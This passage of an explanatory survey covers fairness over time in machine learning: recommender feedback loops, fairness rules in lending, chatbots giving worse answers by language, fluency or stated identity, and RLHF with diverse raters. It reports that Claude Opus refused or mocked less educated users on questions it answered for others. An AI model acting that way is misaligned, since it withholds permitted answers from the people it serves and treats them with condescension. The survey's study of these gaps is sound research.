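De Pasquale and colleagues model a stronger version of this loop, in which recommendations change the users' interests themselves. A user's interest in a topic is a number x between 0 and 1, and each recommendation r moves it a fraction α of the way towards r:

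x(t + 1) = (1 − α)x(t) + αr(t)

A recommender optimized for engagement sets r to 1 for anyone above 0.5 and to 0 for everyone else. If α is 0.1, two people who start at 0.52 and 0.48 reach 0.83 and 0.17 after ten recommendations. Making some recommendations at random kept simulated users away from the extremes but reduced engagement. To lose less engagement, the tutorial suggests requiring some variety in each list and then choosing the most relevant items that provide it.

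Both studies show how such loops could work, but not how strong they are on real services. Mansoury and colleagues used a simulation because they had no access to a live platform. In 2026, De Pasquale and colleagues wrote that long-run data was still hard to obtain and that few models of user behaviour had been tested.

### Fairness rules that make groups leave

Imposing a fairness rule in every round to prevent these gaps can backfire. In the doctoral dissertation *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) identifies cases in which constraints meant to increase fairness make some subgroups significantly worse off. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) shows how this can happen over time, using the same equation for user numbers as Hashimoto and colleagues.

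Suppose an app identifies people by voice and accepts anyone whose recording scores above a threshold. It makes the fewest mistakes with a threshold of 40 for group A and 60 for group B. If the designer can set separate thresholds, each group gets its best one and the groups' sizes don't matter. If everyone must face the same threshold and A is larger, the one that minimises total mistakes is closer to 40. B then has more errors and loses more users, which moves the next threshold even closer to 40.

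Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the scores and starting numbers, this happens with three common rules: the same threshold for both groups, equal acceptance rates, and equal rates of wrongly accepting people. Each rule links the two thresholds, so the larger group has more influence over both. Once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling. If equal numbers join each group and retention eventually reaches 90% for A and 80% for B, A ends up with twice as many users.

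The groups keep their shares if the rule equalises whatever makes people leave. Here that is the error rate, so the designer should require equal error rates. In simulations where errors drove people away, this was the only one of the four rules that kept each group's share in line with its share of new users. Under the other three, one group came to dominate, in some cases even though more people were joining the other group. Results were similar for models trained to predict income from a standard data set, with groups compared by sex, race and nationality, but the departures were again simulated.

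If one group's voices are harder to recognise, the app may be able to equalise error rates only by making more mistakes with the other group. Retention would then be equal, but possibly because both groups had a reason to leave. The designer also needs to know why people leave, and there may be several reasons. For those cases, Zhang and colleagues propose searching for decisions that keep the groups' long-run sizes in proportion to their shares of new users. This requires a model of how people respond to the decisions.

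### Loans that lower credit scores

A fairness rule can also harm people who stay. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) study a bank that lends to anyone above a certain credit score. Borrowers who repay see their scores rise, and those who default see them fall. If a borrower repays with probability ρ, the expected change in score is

Δ = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ)

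where c₊ is the gain from repaying and c₋ is the (negative) change from defaulting. Suppose these are 75 and −150 points. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above 67%. Suppose also that the bank earns 1 unit from each repaid loan and loses 5 from each default, so that it profits only above 83%.

A bank that maximises profit would reject an applicant with a 75% chance of repaying, although the loan would raise that person's credit score by about 19 points on average. A fairness rule that leads the bank to lend to such applicants helps them. But if the rule also leads it to lend to applicants with a 60% chance, their scores fall by an average of 15 points. As the bank lends to more of a disadvantaged group, the group's average score rises to a peak, then declines and eventually falls below where it started.

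Liu and colleagues compare two rules. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group, and equal opportunity requires it to lend to the same share of those who would repay. They prove that either rule can raise a disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it. Demographic parity is particularly risky for a small group, because lending more to that group usually costs the bank less than lending less to the large one, even if many of the extra borrowers default. Equal opportunity is often more cautious, but it can make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it sought only profit.

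The profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's average score in this model, because the chance of repayment it needs to make a profit is higher than the chance at which a loan raises the borrower's score on average. This result also assumes that the bank estimates repayment chances correctly. If it underestimates them for a disadvantaged group, it lends that group too little, and fairness rules are more likely to help. Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct alternative of limiting how much profit the bank may give up, then choosing the lending rate that raises the group's average score the most within that limit. This requires a good prediction of how loans affect borrowers.

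A fairer policy can sometimes benefit the lender too. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, compare policies that minimise

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

where λ is the weight on fairness and unfairness is the rejection rate of the worse-off group. An applicant just below the lender's cut-off costs it almost nothing on average. If that person repays, the lender gains a better customer for the next round. Under these conditions, setting λ to zero is a mistake even for the lender, because some fairer policy leaves it no worse off later and makes at least one side better off.

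The simulation covered 500,000 applicants and used US credit data on white and Black borrowers. A default deducted 150 points and a rejection deducted 50. The lender's own cut-off for Black applicants was a score of about 655.

| Points gained by repaying | Weight on fairness (λ) below which a fairer policy is better | Cut-off for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
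| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

The cut-off for white applicants did not change. When the researchers instead defined unfairness as the gap between the groups' rejection rates, the policy narrowed the gap partly by rejecting more white applicants, who were the majority. Under this definition, the lender's later loss was lowest with no weight on fairness.

A gain for the lender also doesn't prove that borrowers benefited. In one test, defaulting lowered borrowers' scores, while repaying left them unchanged. The test measured the lender's loss by its mistakes, including rejections of people who would have repaid. Lending to more Black applicants led to more defaults, which made those applicants less creditworthy and the lender more accurate, because more of its later rejections were correct. Both lending studies cover only one round of loans and their consequences.

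### Recommenders as control systems

De Pasquale and colleagues make a broader version of this argument for recommenders. They object to treating fairness as something that always reduces performance, and argue that it can improve a platform's overall performance if the operator plans for it over time. Their approach comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with systems such as thermostats and autopilots, which measure the effects of their actions and adjust. The operator chooses a policy β to maximise

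U(v₀, β) + γU(v₁, β) + γ²U(v₂, β) + …

where vₜ is the share of each group that is active at time t, U is a score that combines engagement and fairness, and γ discounts later results. A second equation, vₜ₊₁ = f(vₜ, β), describes how recommendations change the number of active users. An operator that maximises only today's engagement favours the group that is already more active. One that looks ahead may give more attention to the other group now so that its members are still there later.

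In one of the tutorial's examples, a platform has two large groups of 100 users each and a small group of 10. A popular creator's content is worth 0.9 to each user in the large groups but only 0.2 to each user in the small group. A niche creator's content is worth 0.9 to each user in the small group, 0.4 in the second large group and 0.1 in the first. If everyone sees their favourite, the niche creator reaches only 10 of the 210 users. Creators with less than about 10% of the audience tend to leave, and the small group then has to watch the popular creator. The platform could prevent this by also showing the niche creator to 15 people in the second large group.

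| Outcome | First large group (average) | Second large group (average) | Small group (average) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees their favourite | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 189 |
| The niche creator then leaves | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 182 |
| The platform shows the niche creator to 25 people | 0.9 | 0.825 | 0.9 | 181.5 |

Keeping the niche creator makes the small group much better off and is clearly better under maximin, but total benefit is slightly lower than if the creator leaves. With 15 people in the small group instead of 10, showing the niche creator to 26 people would raise the long-run total from 183 to 188. Planning for fairness can therefore increase total benefit, but only if the people it keeps on the platform gain more than everyone else loses.

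The choice of rule also matters. The platform in the example has a third creator, whose content hardly anybody likes. Guaranteeing every creator the same minimum audience would force this content on some users. Guaranteeing each creator an audience in proportion to how relevant their work is would protect the niche creator while almost never requiring the platform to show the third. But if only the third creator expressed some viewpoint, the equal guarantee might be justified even though some users would see content they dislike.

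Once the operator has chosen a long-term target, a simple controller can apply it to each recommendation. Suppose a type of content should get 300 views in 30 days, and after 10 days it has 60 views instead of 100. The controller multiplies the shortfall of 40 by a fixed number, say 0.005, and adds the result, 0.2, to the relevance score of every item of that type. The boost disappears when the content catches up. This reduces relevance less than meeting a quota at every moment would, because the platform can show more of the content on days when interested users are online.

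The controller can keep to a target, but the operator has to choose it, which requires knowing f, the effect of today's recommendations on who will be active months later. De Pasquale and colleagues say that platforms would need models tested against real behaviour, long-term records of the same people, and evidence of what would have happened under other policies. Reinforcement learning could in principle find a policy from experience, but they describe its use in recommenders as still largely experimental.

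## Chatbots that give some users worse answers

A chatbot's answers may be more accurate or complete for some people than for others. In the recommender examples, gaps grew as users left or the data changed. A chatbot can produce a gap without either, because a fixed model can respond differently depending on how well people write, which language they use and what they say about themselves. The benefit here is the quality of the answer, not its speed or the number of answers a subscription allows.

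### The same request in weaker English

Many people write to chatbots in English even though it isn't their first language. To find out how this disadvantages them, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens's *Lost in Translation* (2026) introduced FABLE, a data set of 190,911 English requests for writing help. They started with requests that people had sent to chatbots in Chinese, then had a language model translate each one several times, imitating writers with different levels of English.

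The researchers described each level with a rubric that teachers use for second-language essays. It gives 1 to 4 points for each of five qualities: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation). At the lowest level, one request begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". The highest-level version of the same request has correct grammar and uses "cuisine" instead of "food".

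Zhou and colleagues gave 5,000 of these requests to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had another model grade the answers from 1 to 5. Spelling and grammar mistakes in the requests did not carry over into the answers. But in a separate test on three other models, requests with weaker content, organisation or vocabulary got answers with the same weaknesses.

Weaker requests also got worse answers overall. The analysis covered four qualities of a request, leaving out organisation because it overlapped too much with the others. A request that scored one point higher on any one of the four tended to get an answer graded 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. By these estimates, a request that scores one point higher on all four gains between 0.26 and 0.46 points, more than the roughly 0.21 points gained from a model ten times larger.

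Part of this gap may come from the method. The grader saw a good translation of the original request rather than the version the model received, so an answer could lose marks for missing something that the weak version never conveyed. Human checkers gave 100 of the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, and this score was only weakly related to the level of English. Lost meaning therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The grader's scores agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.55). Also, a model imitated the weak English, and real learners may make different mistakes.

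### The same question in another language

Someone with weak English may also get a worse answer by writing in their own language instead. In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) asked five small and medium-sized open models 20 questions in six languages, on subjects such as health, business and education. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than answers in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese.

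A language model graded these answers too, and it might have marked down anything in Hindi. To check, Jain and Chopra translated some of the English answers into Hindi and some of the Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, even when graded in Hindi, so the problem was in the answers themselves.

Larger and newer models have almost closed the gap between languages on exam questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on 433 questions in Persian and English. The models scored at most 2.5 percentage points higher in English than in Persian, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), GPT-6 Sol correctly answered 171 of 172 medical exam questions in both Spanish and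 English, but a test this easy for the model can't reveal much of a difference.

There is still a clear gap on open questions, where the chatbot has to decide what to include. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models on questions that voters in ten US states might have. In English, 71% of the answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% in Spanish. Every model did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5 fell the least, from 89% to 82%, while Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%.

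Nearly two thirds of the decline came from answers that were unclear or left something out, such as a deadline or what to do without the required identification. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones, or longer, so length does not explain the omissions. To check that they had judged both languages by the same standard, the analysts also compared 300 answers side by side, choosing questions where their ratings for the two languages differed most.

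The researchers asked each question only once and chose states with changing or disputed rules, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The gap also depended on the task. When a question contained a false or misleading claim about elections, the models refuted it 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish.

Earlier tests also found language gaps. Before the 2024 US election, Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* reported that most models did worse in Spanish. The company NewsGuard later audited ten leading chatbots on news topics in seven languages. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) reported in *AI Misinformation Monitor* that the chatbots gave more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English.

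### Changing only who is asking

Researchers can test whether a user's identity affects a chatbot's answers by sending the same request many times and changing only one stated trait. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions. On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. The drop was largest when the biography included both traits.

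Claude Opus also refused to answer these doubly disadvantaged users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% with no biography. Nearly 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking, and some imitated broken English. The researchers acknowledge that their invented biographies may have been caricatures, which could exaggerate the results. People also seldom introduce themselves to a chatbot this way.

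OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ChatGPT's answers change with the user's first name, which it may have stored. The researchers took the first messages of real chats and generated new answers for names associated with different genders and races. They found no significant differences in quality, such as accuracy or clarity. Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers overall, but in more than 2% of stories written by the oldest model. These results are consistent with the previous study, because a first name reveals much less than a biography. But OpenAI tested its own product on private chats, so outsiders can't reproduce the result.

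More recent audits have looked at financial advice, where differences between answers are easy to measure. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, collected 31,734 answers from GPT-4o, by then an old model, for invented people in India. The profiles did not state wealth, income or savings, so GPT-4o estimated these, gave advice and projected what the person would have after following it.

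| Men's total resources compared with women's | Difference in averages | Difference in medians |
|---|---|---|
| Before advice | +60.1% | +8.0% |
| After advice | +46.8% | +20.0% |
| Before advice, district named | +2.5% | 0% |
| After advice, district named | +7.9% | +15.4% |

The averages exaggerate the typical gap because some estimates were very large, especially for older people. Naming the person's home district seems to remove most of the gap in averages, but the profiles that named a district covered only young adults. The gap was largest at age 70, so age may explain the change. The medians changed much less. With the district named, typical men and women started with the same resources, and a 15% gap appeared only in the projections after the advice.

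Women more often got advice about cautious saving and community support, while men got more about investing and starting a business. A language model made these comparisons, and human reviewers agreed with it in 97% of 200 cases. A simple keyword count showed little difference in topics, so the advice seems to differ in emphasis and wording.

Projected resources also differed by caste. They were about 114,000 rupees lower for people from Scheduled Castes, an official category of historically disadvantaged groups, than for people in the General category. Profiles that did not mention caste got estimates close to the General category's, so a user from a Scheduled Caste would have got a higher estimate by leaving caste out.

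Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, tested nine newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Their requests asked what pay or raise an Indian technology worker should expect, what counter-offer to make or what to charge a client. They compared pairs of requests that differed in one stated trait, such as caste, religion, disability or urban or rural location. For two answers a and b, the gap is

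gap = |a − b| / ((a + b) / 2) × 100%

Salaries of 900,000 and 1,100,000 rupees therefore differ by 20%. The average gap was 20.2%, ranging from 8.1% for Gemini 3 Flash to 37.9% for Sarvam 105B, a model developed in India. When requests were written in Hinglish, an everyday mixture of Hindi and English, the average gap rose from 27% to 39% for DeepSeek V3.2 and fell from 14% to 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

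The formula leaves out direction, so an average gap of 20% does not mean any particular group gets 20% less. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured Jains over Muslims, Christians and Sikhs, while Claude Opus 4.7 treated the religions much alike. Nair and colleagues also measured how consistently each model ranked the groups from one question to the next, on a scale from 0 to 1, and no model averaged above 0.35. The rankings were more consistent than chance would produce, but much of the gap may be an arbitrary response to small changes in wording.

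In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, ChatGPT answered one request with either educational or engineering projects, and how often it chose each depended on the user's name. The difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request. For someone who asks many questions, arbitrary differences partly cancel out, but even a small consistent disadvantage adds up.

### Four causes and possible remedies

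Models learn from much less text in some languages than in others. Berman, Kansal and Liu (2025), in *Facts Do Care About Your Language*, asked two Llama 3.1 models 54 school questions and counted the key terms in their answers. The smaller model included 94% of the terms in English but only 27% in Hebrew. The larger one included 97% in English and 69% in Hebrew. Answers in languages with more speakers tended to include more of the terms, although the number of speakers is only a rough guide to how much text a model has learned from.

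More training in a language can help. Jain and Chopra compared two models that different companies had developed from the same original. Sarvam-m, which its developer had adapted for India, gave better answers in English and Hindi, while Magistral did better in English, Chinese and Portuguese. A quicker remedy might be to write the answer in English and then translate it, since translated answers scored higher in Jain and Chopra's check. But literal translation causes other mistakes, such as when some of the Spanish election answers confused polling places with county election offices.

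A model can also look up what it hasn't learned. In the election test, of the answers that cited no sources, only a third were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were. Requiring a web search for such questions in every language might therefore help, but it wouldn't be enough, because the models cited similar kinds of sources in both languages and still left more out in Spanish. De la Fuente and colleagues recommend that developers test whether answers in other languages are as complete as those in English.

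A second cause is that models match the user's style. This can make an answer feel natural, but it also carries weak organisation and vocabulary from the request into the answer. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people can get better answers by expressing their requests more fluently, but the people this would help most are the least able to do it. The chatbot could instead rewrite the request in clear English before answering. If the request lacks necessary details, the chatbot should ask for them.

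Some differences come from guesses about the user. GPT-4o had to guess how much money each of Mahajan's invented people had, and it guessed more for men. A chatbot could ask about savings and income before giving financial advice, and ignore names and traits that are irrelevant to the question. Training can also weaken the influence of such traits. Eloundou and colleagues found that the biases they measured were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller after the later stages of training, which teach a model to give answers people prefer.

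Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that refusals may have a different cause, which is that training discourages a model from answering people it might mislead, even when it can answer correctly. Claude Opus declined to answer some less educated users because a question seemed too technical for them, but gave other users the correct answer. Developers could compare how often a model refuses the same questions from different kinds of users and train it to remove the difference. All nine models in Nair and colleagues' audit rarely refused, but its questions were about pay, which is less likely to prompt refusals than the subjects Claude Opus avoided with some users, such as nuclear power and anatomy.

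### When a different answer is a better one

Giving everyone the same answer is not always fair. A child and a physicist who ask why the sky is blue need different explanations. Eloundou and colleagues write that adapting answers to what people with a certain name tend to want could increase the expected benefit to users, but that a name is an unreliable guide to who someone is.

Suppose 60% of people who write in simple English want a simple explanation and 40% want a full one. If the chatbot has to choose one style for all of them, simple answers satisfy the most people but give too little detail to an engineer who is still learning English. A short answer with an offer of more detail could satisfy both groups, though it would take one extra message. Guessing is hard to justify when the chatbot can easily ask or let the user choose.

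Simpler wording is good adaptation if the answer still contains everything the person needs to act on it. A voter needs to know the deadline whatever language they use. The Spanish election answers fail this test, even though they weren't shorter. Refusing to tell someone a scientific fact because of their education fails it too.

The language of a question may be a reasonable clue to what context would help. When Jain and Chopra translated all the answers into English, a language model could usually identify the language of the question, because the answers drew on the associated culture. Indian examples may well help someone who asks in Hindi about starting a business, though less so if that person lives in London. But factual accuracy shouldn't depend on the language of the question, and it varied significantly when the researchers asked one model the same questions about different countries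 in several languages.

Advice about pay is a harder case. If employers pay some groups less, a lower figure may accurately forecast what someone from one of those groups will be offered. But if the chatbot also recommends asking for less, it helps keep that person's pay low. It would do better to give everyone with the same qualifications the same target and, where relevant, explain that some employers discriminate. Cautious saving may likewise be good advice for someone who says they have little money, but nobody in Mahajan's audit had said so.

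When a chatbot helps with writing, the text often has to suit someone other than the user. A person who uses weak English to ask for a job application probably wants the application to impress an employer, so matching their style would make it less useful. Plain language may be right for a story, and fiction was the only task in FABLE where richer vocabulary in the request was associated with lower grades.

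Automatic grading alone can't settle these questions. The grader in FABLE had no information about the user and scored the level of detail, so it might have marked down an answer that was simple for good reason. A better test would show both versions to people from the affected group, ask which they prefer and check whether they can complete their task with it.

### Memory and long conversations

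ChatGPT can store details about a user and use them in later conversations. Poole-Dayan and colleagues warned in 2024 that this could make unequal treatment worse. One reason is that memory can turn an occasional mistake into a permanent one.

Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a user wants only basic answers. If it judges each conversation afresh, each user gets about five answers that are too simple over 50 conversations. If it stores its first conclusion, 90% of users get none and 10% get 50. The average is the same, but a few people get all the errors. If the mistake is more likely for people who write in weak English, they may make up most of those few. Letting users see and correct what the chatbot has stored would reduce this risk. Memory can also help users, because someone who asks once for full technical detail need not ask again.

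These studies can't show which effect is stronger, because none of them follows the same people over many conversations. De la Fuente and colleagues asked every election question without chat history. FABLE covers only first messages, and Zhou and colleagues wrote that no existing data set was well suited to testing the effect of fluency over many turns. Replaying old chats doesn't solve the problem because, as Eloundou and colleagues point out, if the chatbot's first answer changes, the user's later messages might have changed too.

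Users can sometimes fix a poor first answer by asking again, but that takes time. Suppose each attempt gives a fluent writer a good answer 80% of the time and a less fluent writer a good answer 60% of the time. The fluent writer then needs 1.25 attempts on average to get a good answer, and the less fluent writer needs 1.67. Over 1,000 tasks, the less fluent writer has to send about 420 more messages than the fluent writer, but a study that compared only their final answers would find no gap.

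People may also switch to another language when a chatbot works poorly in their own. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) analysed 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from 2024 and found that people used English disproportionately often in places where models handled the main local languages badly. Those with weak English would then face the penalty that FABLE measures. If a company trained its next model on these conversations, it would also have fewer examples in the languages that most needed improvement. The same kind of feedback loop can make a speech recogniser worse for minority accents.

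## One model trained on the ratings of people who disagree

Some differences in how well a chatbot serves people arise when its developer trains it to give the answers that raters prefer. One rater wants a short answer and another wants every detail, but both usually get the same model. The benefit being distributed here is how much each person values the answers. When no answer suits everyone, the training method determines whose preferences count.

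The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model writes two answers to a question, and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the difference between two answers predicts how often people choose one over the other:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

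This is the Bradley-Terry model. It predicts that people choose A 73% of the time if A scores 1 point higher, and 98% of the time if A scores 4 points higher. The developers then use reinforcement learning to make the language model's answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The reward model gives each answer only one score, and standard training doesn't use information about who made each choice. If 70% of the comparisons come from one group and 30% from another, the model fits the weighted average of the two groups' choices.

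### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 70% of raters value a long answer at 6 and a short one at 5, while the other 30% value a long answer at 1 and a short one at 5.

| Answers | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All long | 6 | 1 | 4.5 |
| All short | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Each group gets its favourite | 6 | 5 | 5.7 |

If the model must treat everyone alike, short answers are better under both the utilitarian sum and maximin. But when raters choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, the majority pick the long answer 73% of the time and the minority 2%. Long answers therefore win 52% of comparisons, and the reward model scores them 0.07 higher.

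The mistake arises because choices are a poor measure of how strong a preference is. The minority's preference is four times as strong as the majority's, but it moves their choices only about twice as far from 50%. If everyone were almost indifferent, with long answers ahead by 0.07, the result would be the same 52%, and long answers really would be best for those people. Even methods designed for diverse preferences generally assume that everyone's preferences are equally strong, according to *MixDPO* (2026).

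Reinforcement learning can then turn a small lead into a large one. With a penalty weight of 0.02, the lead of 0.07 would change an even mix of answers into 97% long ones. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) adds that many developers replace the raters' split with a majority vote before training, which discards how close the vote was.

When there are more than two possible answers, a single reward tends to favour compromises. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally common types of user:

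| Summary | Type A | Type B | Type C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the highest Borda score but the lowest average benefit. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". But maximin would also choose the medium summary, because it is the only one that gives everybody something. The ranking can also depend on which answers the developers included. In another of their examples, raising one answer's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reversed the ranking of the other two.

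### How far one reward must miss a minority

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved a lower bound on this error and proposed training for the worst-off group instead. If φ stands for the parameters of the single reward model and φᵤ for those of a model that fits group u, then

‖φ − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

Here η is the group's share of the raters, D is a limit on the size of the numbers that describe an answer, and ε measures how distinctive the group's choices are. With two groups, ε is the distance between their choices.

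The length example shows where the factor 1 − η comes from. The two groups' chances of choosing the long answer are 71 percentage points apart. The pooled figure of 52% is 50 points from the minority's, or 70% of that distance, and 21 points from the majority's, or 30%. The smaller a group is, the closer its error gets to the full distance. More data doesn't reduce this error, because it comes from averaging the groups. The bound applies to the reward model's parameters, so it doesn't directly show how much worse people would find the answers. A related bound in the same paper covers the final language model.

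### One reward for each cluster of raters

MaxMin-RLHF first sorts the raters into clusters. The developers choose the number of clusters and start with one reward model for each. The program assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its raters' choices, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing.

This requires several choices from each person. In the length example, 39% of those who pick the short answer in a single comparison belong to the majority. A rater who picks it in all five of five comparisons almost certainly belongs to the minority, since a majority rater would do so in only about one in 700 sets of five.

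The program then trains the language model to improve results for whichever cluster is worst off. At each step, it estimates every cluster's average reward from the model's current answers and adjusts the model to raise the lowest average. As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty keeps the model close to its original version.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tried this with GPT-2, a small language model, on film reviews. They generated preferences for a majority (80%) that wanted positive reviews and a minority (20%) that wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. These preferences were easy to reconcile because they did not conflict.

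The next experiment used Tulu2-7B, a larger model, with three pairs of groups that had different preferences. GPT-4 simulated the raters and judged the results. The table shows how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices for one pair. It also shows how often the trained model's answers beat the original model's, averaged over the three pairs.

| Training | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
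|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 67% | 70% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 73% | 49% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72% | 45% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 72% | 42% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 56.6% | 57.2% |

With ten majority raters for each minority rater, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss, and training on it gave them worse answers than the original model did. MaxMin-RLHF's win rate for the minority was 12 points higher, and the majority did no worse. But the researchers learned MaxMin-RLHF's clusters from equal numbers of majority and minority raters, so the closest comparison is with the single reward model trained at a 1:1 ratio. In that comparison, the minority's gain is about four points, which could be chance with only 50 test questions.

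### When the worst-off group is also small

A reward model for a small cluster has little data to learn from. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF came close to treating the groups equally only once the minority reached about 20%, the share Chakraborty and colleagues had used.

Their remedy uses all the raters' choices to train a shared set of traits, such as correctness or brevity, and uses each group's own choices only to determine how much weight that group gives each trait. In a test on school mathematics problems, the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step ones, while both wanted correct answers. When the minority made up 5% of raters, its average score was 0.29 with shared traits and 0.14 with MaxMin-RLHF. A model trained on the true preferences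 scored about 0.41. At 15% and 20%, MaxMin-RLHF did slightly better, so sharing seems to help mainly when a group has too few raters to train its own reward model.

### How much average benefit training can lose

A developer who cares only about average benefit also has reason to worry. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study a method's distortion, which is the best possible average benefit divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case. They put benefits on a scale from 0 to 1 and use β for how reliably raters choose the answer they value more. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

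(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5 for β = 10. More reliable choices make the guarantee worse, because someone who always picks the better answer reveals nothing about how much better it is.

Suppose β is 5. A fifth of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. Every answer then wins about half its comparisons, so we can't tell from the choices which one is special. Yet the special answer's average benefit is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

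For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice the lowest possible, and it can grow exponentially when the model has to stay close to the original. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lowest possible distortion in both cases. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons, averaged over the raters, instead of using a single score. These are worst-case results, so they don't measure how much benefit users of a typical chatbot lose.

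Nash learning's guarantee covers the average across users, but not each group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. The method keeps a separate mix of answers for each group, and someone who belongs to several groups gets a weighted blend of those groups' mixes. Each comparison a rater makes updates the mixes for all of that rater's groups.

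They tested it on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, grouping people by age, gender, coffee expertise, whether they had children and whether they worked from home. They measured distortion directly from the ratings.

| Method | Distortion for the worst-served group, coffee | The same, answers to "Why is the sky blue?" |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Nash learning, same mix for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
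| Brodkey and colleagues' method | 1.08 | 1.07 |

In the coffee test, Nash learning raised the average benefit but served the worst-off group less well than choosing at random. The second test used ratings from a language model playing 16 kinds of people. The new method did best in both tests, but it needs a list of groups in advance and information about which ones each user belongs to.

### Between the average and the worst-off group

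Developers can also choose a compromise between average and worst-group performance. One version of *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) trains a single model to minimise

(1 − χ) × average loss + χ × loss of the worst-served group

where loss measures how badly the model fits a group's choices. Setting χ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives all the weight to the worst-served group, much like the robust training that Hashimoto and colleagues used for autocomplete, but with known groups. *Projection Optimization* (2025) offers a wider family of welfare functions with maximin at one end. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compared fixed rules with one that adjusts the groups' weights during training. The adaptive rule served the worst-off group better than simple averaging did,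 while keeping average performance competitive.

Such rules need more information than one anonymous choice per person. Halpern and colleagues describe research showing that a single comparison from each rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons from each rater are enough to optimise any welfare function, under some conditions on the form of people's preferences.

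### Rewards without a common zero

Maximin has to identify the worst-off group, but comparisons reveal only differences between answers. Adding 10 to all of one group's rewards would predict exactly the same choices. In the length example, the choices show that the majority prefer long answers by 1 and the minority prefer short ones by 4. The mix that maximin selects then depends on how the developer sets the scales:

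| Scale | Share of short answers |
|---|---|
| The original values (6 and 5; 1 and 5) | 100% |
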